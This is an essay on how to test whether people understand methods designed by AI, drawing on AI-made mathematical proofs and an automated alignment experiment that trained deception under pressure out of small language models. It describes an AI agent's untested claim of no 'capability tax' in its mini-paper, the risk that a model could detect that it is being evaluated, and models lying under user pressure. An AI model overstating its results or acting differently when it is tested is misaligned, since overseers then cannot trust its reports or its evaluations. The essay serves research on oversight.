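# Testing whether people understand a method designed by an AI

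## What it means to understand a method that an AI designed

An AI-designed method is a procedure (an algorithm, a training technique, a proof technique) whose main ideas came from an AI system. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and researchers have started giving AI agents parts of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The people who rely on such a method did not work it out themselves, and usually learn it from a written account. The explainer, who writes that account, may also be an AI. People may feel that they follow the method. To find out whether they do, an examiner can give a test to each person, called the examinee.

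People often mistake a method that works, or one whose results have been verified, for a method that someone understands. A method works if it gives the results its users want, and its results are verified if they have been checked and found correct. Both can be true even if nobody knows why the results hold. A neural network that beats a chess grandmaster works, but as Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, no human can look at its matrices and say what chess insight wins the games. Nobody has proved that its moves are the best ones either. Understanding can also exist without the other two. Nineteenth-century physicists reasoned fluently about the luminiferous aether, the medium they thought light travelled through, even though it does not exist.

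Mathematics shows the gap between verification and understanding most cleanly, because verification there is about as good as it gets anywhere.

### Two proofs that passed the check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them every day, but mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can reach a point where the equations stop giving a sensible answer. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a million dollars for each solution. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a case where this happens. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens (units of text), at a cost of $6–10 million. The result was a 166-page manuscript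 and a version of the proof in Lean.

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013. Mathematicians like it because it spares them from repeatedly checking one another's work by hand, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. An author using Lean writes the theorem and every step of the argument as code, including the steps that an ordinary paper leaves for a trained reader to fill in. A small core program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the axioms of logic or from something it has already accepted. If there is a gap, the code does not compile. This is close to the definition of proof that Nesterov traces to David Hilbert. That definition does not mention a reader and describes a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, one of the form "A" and one of the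 form "A implies B".

OpenAI's Lean code compiled, and few of the mathematicians NPR contacted doubted the result, but they complained that they learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much" because the manuscript doesn't indicate which parts are important, which are routine, and where each idea feeds into the rest. Some of this criticism deserves less weight. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who called it "a terribly written paper", had been working on a rival solution and was in a public quarrel with OpenAI, and he conceded that his own heavily AI-influenced draft was not well written either. The mathematicians also gave their verdicts only two weeks after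 the announcement. Gómez-Serrano thought that the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

The second case is more extreme, because at first there was no paper. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is one half. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note with a link to about 17 million lines of Lean code, a proof he had made with Anthropic's model Claude. In the note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he admitted that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He also mentioned a write-up of more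 than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages, which is still too long to be of much use to a reader.

One day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprinted in full, sets out four checks that together show how much verification can establish.

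- The theorem in the code has to be the real Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording in Mathlib, which predates the proof: *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports it.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same raw file of the proof.
- The code has to prove that theorem and not some lookalike. Two independent tools compared what Alpöge had proved with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's wording.
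- The proof has to be valid. Several checkers went through it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, and two of the checkers come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false proof.

The third and fourth checks address real risks. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent sure of the result but warned that one has to make sure a Lean verification is "proving the thing that you want it to be proving". Lean has also had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the security firm used a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, to get a bogus proof of the theorem accepted. The remedy is to run several kernels that different people wrote in different languages. Hindustan Times'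 *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

The verification was very strong, but it did not explain the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities recognized this and closed by looking forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the best-known advocates of Lean, said more bluntly, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand, according to the report in Off the Kuff.

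This gap existed before AI. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, once asked for a formal check of one of his own proofs, which he still had doubts about. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team under Johan Commelin verified and simplified his argument "without fully understanding the proof". But Scholze understood it well enough to have written it. For at least a few days, possibly no one understood the Riemann proof that well.

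The gap then began to close. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the code to a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote an account of the mathematical ideas with help from Claude and two other AI systems, setting out the core argument in 15 steps. The version of 22 November was 265 pages long, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes it as still incomplete. One central idea, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises it, is to build objects that are both highly divisible and limited in size, and to use the conflict between these properties. A nonzero whole number cannot be smaller than a number that divides it, so requiring a quantity to be both very divisible and very small can lead to a contradiction. On 2 December Olga Holtz of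 Berkeley posted the six-page *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) credits with finally making the logical core accessible.

A short and elegant account of the proof does not show how many of its readers can now do something with the proof that they could not do before. According to Root.cz, two much longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, were largely the work of AI and had not had a full independent human review by the start of December.

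In interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement and summarised in Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished two reasons why people might not understand a proof. The explanation may be poor, or the proof may be so complex that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. Better writing fixes only the first problem. The Riemann proof looked hopeless on 20 November, but much of the difficulty turned out to be clutter. This is a reason to be cautious about calling an AI-designed method beyond human understanding just because its first description is unreadable.

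### Understanding as a set of abilities

Verification in Lean has a clear finish, since the code compiles or it doesn't. Understanding is harder to measure because it is more than a feeling that a method makes sense, and asking people whether they understand is a poor way to measure it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn how a simulated AI sorted graphs into two classes, with highlighted regions on each graph as the explanation. The researchers varied how accurately the highlights marked the region that decided the class. People's ratings of their own experience tracked their measured performance only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. In the other groups, where a warning would be most useful, the ratings were uninformative about performance.

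The alternative is to treat understanding as a set of things a person can do. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt developed an influential version of this view in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. His example is a gas in a closed container. Someone who understands the theory that a gas is a swarm of moving molecules can see without an equation that heating the gas makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. Someone who has only the formula can get the same answer more precisely, but has to calculate it each time and has little else to reason from when the formula does not quite fit the case.

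The criterion also applies to proofs. A mathematician who understood the Riemann proof in this sense could say, before reading any of the code, roughly where the one half comes from and which step would fail if the objects in the proof were a little less divisible.

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), by Kristian Barman, de Regt and others, widens de Regt's criterion beyond a single ability and proposes a common test for people and AI systems. It distinguishes questions that require information, questions that require arranging that information into an explanation, and questions about how things would have turned out under different circumstances. Someone can answer the first kind from memory, but the last kind is much harder to fake because there are far more possible changes than anyone could prepare answers for.

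Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people, have reached a similar view. Timo Speith and co-authors argued in 2024 that the field should think of understanding in terms of abilities, partly because experimenters can measure them. Baer and colleagues adopt an account of this kind, in which showing an ability is evidence of understanding but no single ability fully captures it.

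Binary search, for example, finds a name in an alphabetical list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. Memorising these steps is enough to carry them out, but a person who understands them can do much more.

| Ability | What the person can do with binary search |
|---|---|
| Predict | Say that a list of 1,000 names needs at most about 10 looks |
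| Explain | Say why: each look halves what is left, and ten halvings reduce 1,000 to about one |
| Foresee the effect of a change | Say that the method fails if the list is out of order |
| Modify | Adapt it to find the first of several identical names |
| Apply elsewhere | Use the same idea to find which of 1,000 successive edits to a program introduced a bug |

An examiner can ask for and mark everything in the right-hand column. The column also helps interpret the mathematicians' complaints about the Navier–Stokes manuscript. When Gómez-Serrano could not tell the important parts from the routine ones, he lacked the means to predict what would happen if a part changed. Buckmaster was describing the last row when he told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would yield "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids".

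The main objection is that a person might have these abilities and still not grasp why the method works. A student who has practised on enough past papers can pass an exam in a subject they don't understand. In principle, someone with an enormous table of questions and answers could even look up the right reply every time without understanding any of it.

An experiment by Baer and colleagues provides some evidence for this worry. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the simulated AI's decisions on 20 more without it. This tests forward simulation, which means predicting what an unaltered system or method will do on a new case. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what pattern the AI had used. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it shows that this happens but is weak evidence of how often.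 These participants may have learned the right pattern without being able to put it into words, or they may have relied on another feature that happened to occur alongside it. The difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on them, because in the second case their predictions will fail when the two features no longer occur together, and no one could tell this from their scores.

The usual reply accepts that any one ability can be present without understanding, and asks for several, tested with questions that the examinee could not have prepared for. The two kinds of participant in that experiment would give the same answers to more questions of the same kind, but different answers if the examiner changed the graphs so that the two features no longer went together. The answer table has the same weakness, because it would have to grow without limit to cover altered versions of a method,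 requests to repair it, and problems from a different field. A person who could meet all of these demands without a table would have something hard to distinguish from a grasp of why the method works. A philosopher can still insist that some inner insight might be missing, but it is hard to say how its absence would affect whether to trust the person's judgement about the method.

A finite test cannot prove that someone understands a method. An examiner tests a few abilities with a few questions and infers the rest, so the result is always a matter of degree and depends on how well the examiner chose the questions.

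### Why alignment methods are a harder case

A mathematician who never understands the Riemann proof can still use the theorem, because the check in Lean is enough if they only need to know that the statement is true. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, took this view in the interviews that Head Topics summarises. He said that high confidence in correctness would be a great achievement even if nobody understood the proof at first. People disagree about whether to insist on understanding something before relying on it, but in mathematics they can at least do without understanding. The same is roughly true of most ordinary algorithms, since users can run them and measure how well they do.

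This option may not exist for alignment methods. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues give the fullest statement of the problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to show that the next, more capable AI is safe. Researchers need to know whether that AI will take harmful actions when it is in a position to do so, but nobody can safely put it in that position and watch. They have to measure something else instead, such as its honesty in tests, the behaviour of weaker models or signals from inside the network, and then judge how well those results indicate whether it will act harmfully.

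That judgement is what Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task. Fuzzy tasks lack the clear, agreed criteria of success that experts have for crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Scientists have long made such errors and have mostly corrected them by iteration. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether because Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 failed to detect it and Einstein's theory of 1905 did not need it. Alignment researchers lack a safe way to do the same. If their assessment is too optimistic, they may discover the mistake only by deploying a misaligned AI, and by then it could be too late to correct anything.

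They argue that errors are harder to catch when an AI is involved, even if it has no intention to deceive. Developers train these systems on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. Some mistakes will also be unlike those humans make. For example, an agent might choose a file name from which the AI under evaluation can tell that it is being tested, and a human researcher would hardly think to check for that. Some proposed solutions may also depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

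This is an argument, not an experimental result, and much of it concerns systems more capable than today's, but its central premise seems hard to deny. Mathlib contains no formal statement that a given model will behave well after deployment, and there is no proof of this for a kernel to check. People deciding whether to rely on an AI-designed alignment method will therefore depend much more on the reasons it should work, including reasons to think that good results on the substitute measures will carry over to untried cases.

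Bowkis and colleagues look for ways to train AI agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably, either by training them on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over, or by splitting hard tasks into parts that people can supervise. They do not propose testing the human reviewers, but both approaches need someone to judge whether the skill did carry over or whether the parts combine into a sound whole. A reviewer who can recite the case for an alignment method but cannot say what would happen if one of its assumptions failed is poorly placed to make that judgement. Without a test, the reviewer and others may not notice this gap in understanding.

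## Deciding what must be understood, by whom, and under what conditions

Before writing any questions, an examiner has to decide who will be tested, what they should know about the method, and what help they may use. These choices determine what a score can mean. Someone who answers well with the documentation open and a colleague beside them may not be able to answer alone a month later.

### A method for keeping a model honest under pressure

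*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, choose an idea and describe it in a short "mini-paper" before it had any results. A separate copy of Claude compared the mini-paper with the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome.

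One of the ten behaviours was deception, defined narrowly as saying something under pressure that the model contradicts when it isn't under pressure. For example, Gemma-2-2B, a small model with about two billion parameters, normally says that Australia's capital is Canberra. It may say Sydney instead if a user offers it a $200 tip to say what they want to hear, or asks it to continue a passage claiming that the capital is Sydney.

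The best AI-proposed method against this is called Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing. It works as follows.

1. Ask the untrained model a few hundred everyday questions without any pressure, and save its answers. These stand for what the model believes.
2. Ask again with pressure added, and train the model to give the saved answer anyway. Keep some unpressured questions in the mix so that its ordinary answers don't drift.
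3. Plant a false statement in a text and ask the model to continue truthfully. The target is a fixed correction of three to five words followed by the model's own answer. The false statements come from lists of 50 common facts (capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and so on), with each item given an answer that belongs to another.
4. Do the same with the true statement in an otherwise identical text. This time the target has no correction and simply carries on.
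5. Add harmless formatting instructions to some prompts, and train the model on answers that a program has confirmed obey them. Otherwise the model might learn to ignore any text that comes with a question.
6. Mix in general requests with the model's own answers, and train once on the resulting 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Change only a small add-on to the attention layers, which carry information between words, and freeze the layers that are thought to store facts.

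Steps 3 and 4 are distinctive. The model can't get both kinds of text right by always contradicting or always accepting statements, so its response has to depend on whether the statement is true.

The training itself is ordinary. Write D for the set of examples, x for a prompt, a for its target answer and a_t for the answer's t-th token. Training minimises

L = −(1/|D|) Σ_(x,a) Σ_t log π(a_t | a_<t, x),

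where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far. In other words, training makes the target answers more likely. Anything clever about the method lies in how it pairs prompts with answers.

The evaluator scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score: (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). A method that raised a model's score from 0.40 to 0.88 would have closed 80 per cent of the gap. The evaluator combined the results from three sets of deception questions with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on one set got zero overall. The agents made 163 proposals against deception, and the best closed 82 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues reprint Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing as the best AI method for deception, so it is presumably the one that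 reached 82 per cent.

According to Anthropic's summary of the work, six ideas from experienced safety researchers closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, and the best one that kept the model's general abilities intact closed 51 per cent. The comparison favours the AI, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI's 82 per cent is the best of many noisy scores. The best human idea also shared the core of the AI's method, which was to train the model towards the answers it gives when it is not under pressure.

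The method also beat the untrained model on a deception benchmark that the agents never saw, and on a version of Gemma that is 4.5 times as large. Other results were less impressive. Chen and colleagues ran an audit in which another AI invents scenarios and then rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. The untrained model scored 7.5 and the winning method 5.7, but a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4. So the audit gives no evidence that the last benchmark gains made the model more honest. The trained model also scored roughly 10 points out of 100 lower on a test of following instructions. That drop is within the margin of error for a test of 200 prompts, but step 5 was meant to prevent this kind of damage.

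Before training, the agent wrote in its mini-paper that the change would generalise "without a capability tax". This claim was untested, but someone who learned the method only from the mini-paper could easily believe it.

### What the examinee should know

An examinee should know what the method does, why it should work, when it should fail, and which of its parts matter.

The six steps cover most of what the method does. Readers are most likely to misunderstand the word "truth". The training targets are the model's own answers, and the mini-paper describes no step for checking them against the facts, so the method trains the model to stick to its answers, right or wrong. The best human proposal did include such a check. It kept only facts on which the model's repeated answers agreed with each other and with a published answer.

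The argument that the method should work depends on the assumption that the model still has the right answer under pressure but doesn't give it. If pressure instead destroyed the answer, training the model to report it would make little sense. Some evidence supports the assumption. The human researcher whose proposal Chen and colleagues reprint cites an experiment on the same model, in which researchers copied internal activity from a prompt without pressure into one with pressure. Resistance to pressure rose from 49 to 86 per cent.

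The mechanism also suggests two ways the method could fail. Training of this kind could make the model more stubborn when it is wrong and the user is right. It may also miss subtle falsehoods, because swapping answers within a list of capitals produces crude errors such as "the capital of Australia is Paris", but never "Sydney", which is not a capital. Both are inferences from the design, so an examiner would have to test them before marking anyone wrong for disagreeing. Chen and colleagues add a third limit. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and warn that a fix for one may not work for the other.

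Nobody yet knows which parts of the deception method matter. Finding out would take an ablation, an experiment that removes or disables one part of a method to see what it contributes, and Chen and colleagues report none. They did compare ingredients of their method for sycophancy, a model's habit of caving to what the user believes. Plain training on target answers closed at most 6 per cent of the gap there, and most of the improvement came from a different training objective. But the deception method uses plain training on target answers and does very well, so the sycophancy finding doesn't apply to it. If an examiner asks which part of the deception method matters most, a good answer today is a reasoned guess, with the admission that nobody has measured it.

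### From the list to the questions

Mathematics teachers have faced a similar problem, because students can often recite a proof without understanding it. *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2012), by Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and co-authors, divides understanding of a proof into seven types that an examiner can test. The first three concern individual statements, and the other four the proof as a whole. With small changes, all seven types also apply to a method designed by an AI.

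| Type of question | Sample question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | The method trains the model to be "honest". Honest to what? | To the answer it gives without pressure, which may be wrong |
| Status of a claim | Did this experiment show that the frozen layers store facts? | No, the agent took that from earlier research |
| Justification | Why does the training include true planted statements? | Without them, the model could succeed by contradicting every planted statement |
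| Summary | Explain the method in two sentences to a colleague in another field. | Give the unpressured answer under pressure; correct planted statements only if they are false |
| Structure | Which examples protect the model's other abilities? | Formatting examples protect obedience to harmless instructions; unpressured questions and general requests protect ordinary answers |
| Transfer | Adapt the idea to a model that obeys instructions hidden in web pages. | Pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user or the page gives the instruction |
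| Illustration | Suppose the model thinks Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. What would step 3 teach it? | To correct a false capital and then say "Istanbul", which reinforces the mistake |

A correct proof doesn't stop working when someone applies it to a new case, so the seven types include no questions about failure. They also include none about how much each part contributes. An examiner of methods needs to add both. One question could ask whether the method would help if a company instructed the trained model to hide a product recall from its customers. There is no good reason to expect that it would, since the model would be lying on instruction. Another could ask what would happen to the model's answers if the true planted statements were left out, and how sure the examinee is of the prediction.

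Some of the questions are more informative than others. An examinee could copy the answers on justification and structure almost word for word from the mini-paper, so a test made up mainly of such questions would measure reading rather than understanding. The Istanbul question requires examinees to work through the procedure in their heads on a case the agent never discussed.

The examiner should fix the questions and the marking scheme before anyone sits the test. Chen and colleagues similarly froze the mini-papers before training so that an agent couldn't adjust its reasons to fit the result. The questions also need to stay secret from whoever writes the explanations.

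### Who takes the test, and with what help

The natural person to test is the one who will decide whether to rely on the method, or whose advice will settle that decision. A high score from the best available expert shows that someone can understand the method, but it is little evidence that the person who approves its use understands it.

A team often makes the decision, and it can score far better than any of its members. Suppose three people each know the answers to 60 per cent of the questions, with gaps that fall at random, and the group recognises a right answer whenever one of them gives it. The group fails only when all three fail, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4 per cent of the time, so it scores about 94 per cent. Real colleagues tend to share gaps, so the advantage is usually smaller. The team's score also doesn't show whether any one person could connect the training data to the audit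 results, or what would be lost if a member left. If the team will decide together, it makes sense to test it as a group and then test each member alone. The difference between the scores shows how much the result depends on keeping the team intact.

Whether to allow notes depends on what the person will need to do. A reviewer of Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing would have the mini-paper on their desk, so there is little reason to make them memorise the number of training examples. If notes are allowed, the examiner has to drop questions that the notes answer. A test without notes is useful if the person will need to notice problems unprompted, for example when a colleague proposes in a meeting to use the method on a model with many false beliefs. Someone who has to look up what "honest" means in this method won't raise the objection before the meeting moves on.

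If the examinee may consult an AI, the score measures how well the two perform together, and it can be high even if the person understands almost nothing. Such a test is realistic for people who will always work with the same assistant. But it can't show whether they would notice if the assistant was wrong, so an examiner who cares about that needs at least one round without the assistant.

Right after reading an account of the method, an examinee can answer many questions by remembering its wording, so a good score mostly shows that they could follow the account. But months may pass between a method's approval and the first sign that something is wrong. A second test after a few weeks, with new questions of the same types, comes closer to measuring what the person will still know by then. Because a second test costs more and some people won't come back for it, a sensible compromise is to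 give everyone the immediate test and retest only those responsible for the decision.

### Why the examiner cannot simply ask

All this takes more work than asking people whether they understand, and organisations do rely on people's own statements that they do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of an earlier experiment with Claude agents, reports that people could still interpret what the agents had done and why. It also warns that later ideas might become an "alien science" that humans struggle to check. The first claim may well be true, but it rests on people's reports of their own understanding, which psychologists have found unreliable.

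The classic evidence comes from 12 studies that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In the first, 16 graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, mostly devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of them worked and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this tendency to overestimate one's understanding until asked to explain it the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for procedures, stories and facts such as the names of capital cities, which counts against the idea that people are simply overconfident about everything.

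Like a lock, an AI-designed method has named parts, each with an obvious purpose, and a reader who recognises them all can feel that they know how the whole thing works.

Michael Chromik and co-authors found the same illusion with explanations of AI decisions. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), they showed people without technical training how much each input had pushed individual predictions up or down, and left them to work out how the system behaved in general. In a supervised study with 40 participants and an online study with 107, participants' sense of understanding declined once the researchers examined it.

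Zana Buçinca and co-authors compared ratings with performance in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). In two online experiments and a smaller in-person study, people judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. How much they trusted the system and liked its explanations did not predict how well they decided. Results from an artificial task, in which people only had to predict the AI's answer, did not predict results on the real decisions either. This is one more reason to base a test on what the examinee will actually have to do, since even an objective test can measure the wrong thing.

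The newer experiment by Baer and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since ratings tracked performance only when the explanations were fully correct. But most of this evidence comes from laypeople or from students outside their own field, and alignment researchers might judge their own understanding more accurately.

### Experts disagree as well

Some evidence on experts comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. For the benchmark, ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals that Claude had written. Four researchers read each proposal, scored it from 1 to 5, and stated how confident they were. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

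Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement was only slightly higher when the researcher felt strongly confident (59 per cent) than when confidence was weak (56 per cent). After the discussions, agreement was 68 per cent when confidence was strong and 46 per cent when it was weak. The numbers are small (65 comparisons in the strongly confident group), and overall agreement didn't improve. But it looks as if the researchers became better at telling which of their judgements would hold up after having to defend them to someone. That would fit what Rozenblit and Keil saw when people tried to explain how a lock works.

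For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. Even on these clear cases, they estimate that other researchers agree only 77 per cent of the time. A stricter comparison, possible for 50 of the pairs, gives 83 per cent. Some of the disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because a researcher had misread the text. Time pressure probably contributed, since researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before discussion.

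AI markers are not yet a solution. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, and most did no better than chance. The benchmark also can't show which researchers were right. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that the benchmark scores answers against expert preferences rather than how the research turned out.

Judging a proposal is more subjective than marking an answer about the Istanbul example, so markers of a comprehension test should agree more often than this. But some answers call for the same kind of judgement, such as whether a predicted failure is plausible. Suppose two experts are each right with probability p on a question with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 68 per cent of the time, each is right 80 per cent of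 the time. An examinee who knew every answer would score only 80 per cent on average against a key written by one of them, and might fail a test with a pass mark of 85.

When an experiment can settle a question, running it is better than asking an expert for the answer. Experiments on Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing are quick, since one training run takes about half an hour on a single chip. An examiner could remove the true planted statements, retrain the model, and mark predictions against the measured result. When no experiment can settle a question, two experts can mark the answers separately and then discuss any they marked differently. If they still disagree, the examiner should drop the question.

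## Asking people to predict what the method will do

In forward simulation, people predict what an unaltered method will do on a new case. Their answers are the easiest kind to mark because someone can run the method and compare the result with the prediction, so no panel of experts has to agree on the right answer.

Most of the evidence about this test comes from classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. A classifier sorts an input in a fraction of a second, whereas an alignment method has to train a model before it produces a result to predict. But researchers found most of the ways the test can go wrong while using it with classifiers, and the same mistakes are easy to make when testing alignment methods.

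### How to run the test

1. Draw the test cases at random from the situations in which people will use the method, and keep them out of the explanation.
2. Show every examinee some worked cases with their results but no explanation, and record their predictions for the test cases.
3. Split the examinees at random. One group studies the explanation, while a control group spends the same time going over the worked cases again.
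4. Take the explanation away and have both groups predict again. Don't reveal any test results in between.
5. Score both rounds and work out how much the explanation added.

That last number is the simulatability gain. In its simplest form,

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

With two rounds and a control group it becomes

gain = (E₂ − E₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where E and C are the shares of correct predictions in the explained group and the control group, and the subscripts mark the round. Suppose the explained group goes from 58 to 72 per cent and the control group from 58 to 64. The gain is 14 − 6 = 8 points, because practice alone was worth six.

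To find out whether somebody understands a method, an examiner should compare that person's accuracy with the control group's. The gain between rounds measures how much the explanation helped. An engineer who had already worked out the method from its code might score 90 per cent in both rounds, so her gain would be zero even though she understood the method.

Taking the explanation away before people predict the output matters because many explanations make the prediction trivial. In the test that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, people see an input together with its explanation and predict the output. LIME, a popular technique, lists the words or numbers that pushed a classifier towards its decision, but it also gives the predicted probability, so a reader can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point to three earlier studies that used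 the same cases for explaining and for testing.

People can also score well by using common sense. The film-review classifier in Hase and Bansal's experiment was right about 81 per cent of the time, so someone who judged every review correctly would have predicted its output about 81 per cent of the time while knowing nothing about it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases on which the classifier was wrong as often as it was right, which reduced that strategy's score to 50 per cent.

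The choice of cases also determines how well a person can predict the method's output by comparing each case with similar ones. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, deliberately draws its test questions from a different range than its examples. Someone who has only noticed which answers tend to go with which questions can predict answers to questions that fall between the examples, but will struggle with questions outside their range.

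### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest of the early experiments. The researchers recruited 1,250 people online and showed most of them a model that estimates the sale price of flats in New York. The model was a simple weighted sum; for example, each bathroom added $350,000. Some people saw a version with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others a version with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, and for the other half the model was a black box. All versions gave the same estimate for nearly every flat, so only the presentation differed.

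Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people practise on ten flats and then guess the model's estimates for twelve new ones. They measured the simulation error |m − u|, where m is the model's estimate and u is the person's guess at it. As expected, people who saw the two-input model with its weights had the lowest error. Surprisingly, those who saw all eight weights did worse than those who saw no weights, though this comparison was not part of the original plan.

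The people with the simple, visible model could see its weights while they guessed, so they could have calculated its predictions. Their guesses show that they could use the formula, but not that they understood the model best. Explaining without the formula why the model predicts a higher price for one flat than another would take more understanding.

The last two flats tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate was far too high because it ignored the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this bad estimate than people with the black box did, even though seeing the weights should have helped them notice the error. A second experiment with 750 new participants and ordinary American prices gave the same result.

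Two more experiments suggest that people who saw the model's weights were too busy with the numbers to notice when a flat was unusual, such as a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. When people had to write down their own estimate before they saw the model, those who were shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than those shown the weights in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Whatever the cause, a person's good score at predicting a method is poor evidence that they will notice when its result is wrong.

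### Which explanations help

Hase and Bansal tested explanations more strictly, but on far fewer people (32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics). One model classified film reviews, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new cases again.

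The study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, short rules, similar known cases and a combination of several kinds. Before seeing any explanation, students predicted about 70 per cent of the decisions correctly in the forward test. After seeing the explanations, their accuracy changed by between -2.6 and +5.7 percentage points, with margins of error between 8.5 and 12 points. So none of the five clearly helped students predict new cases.

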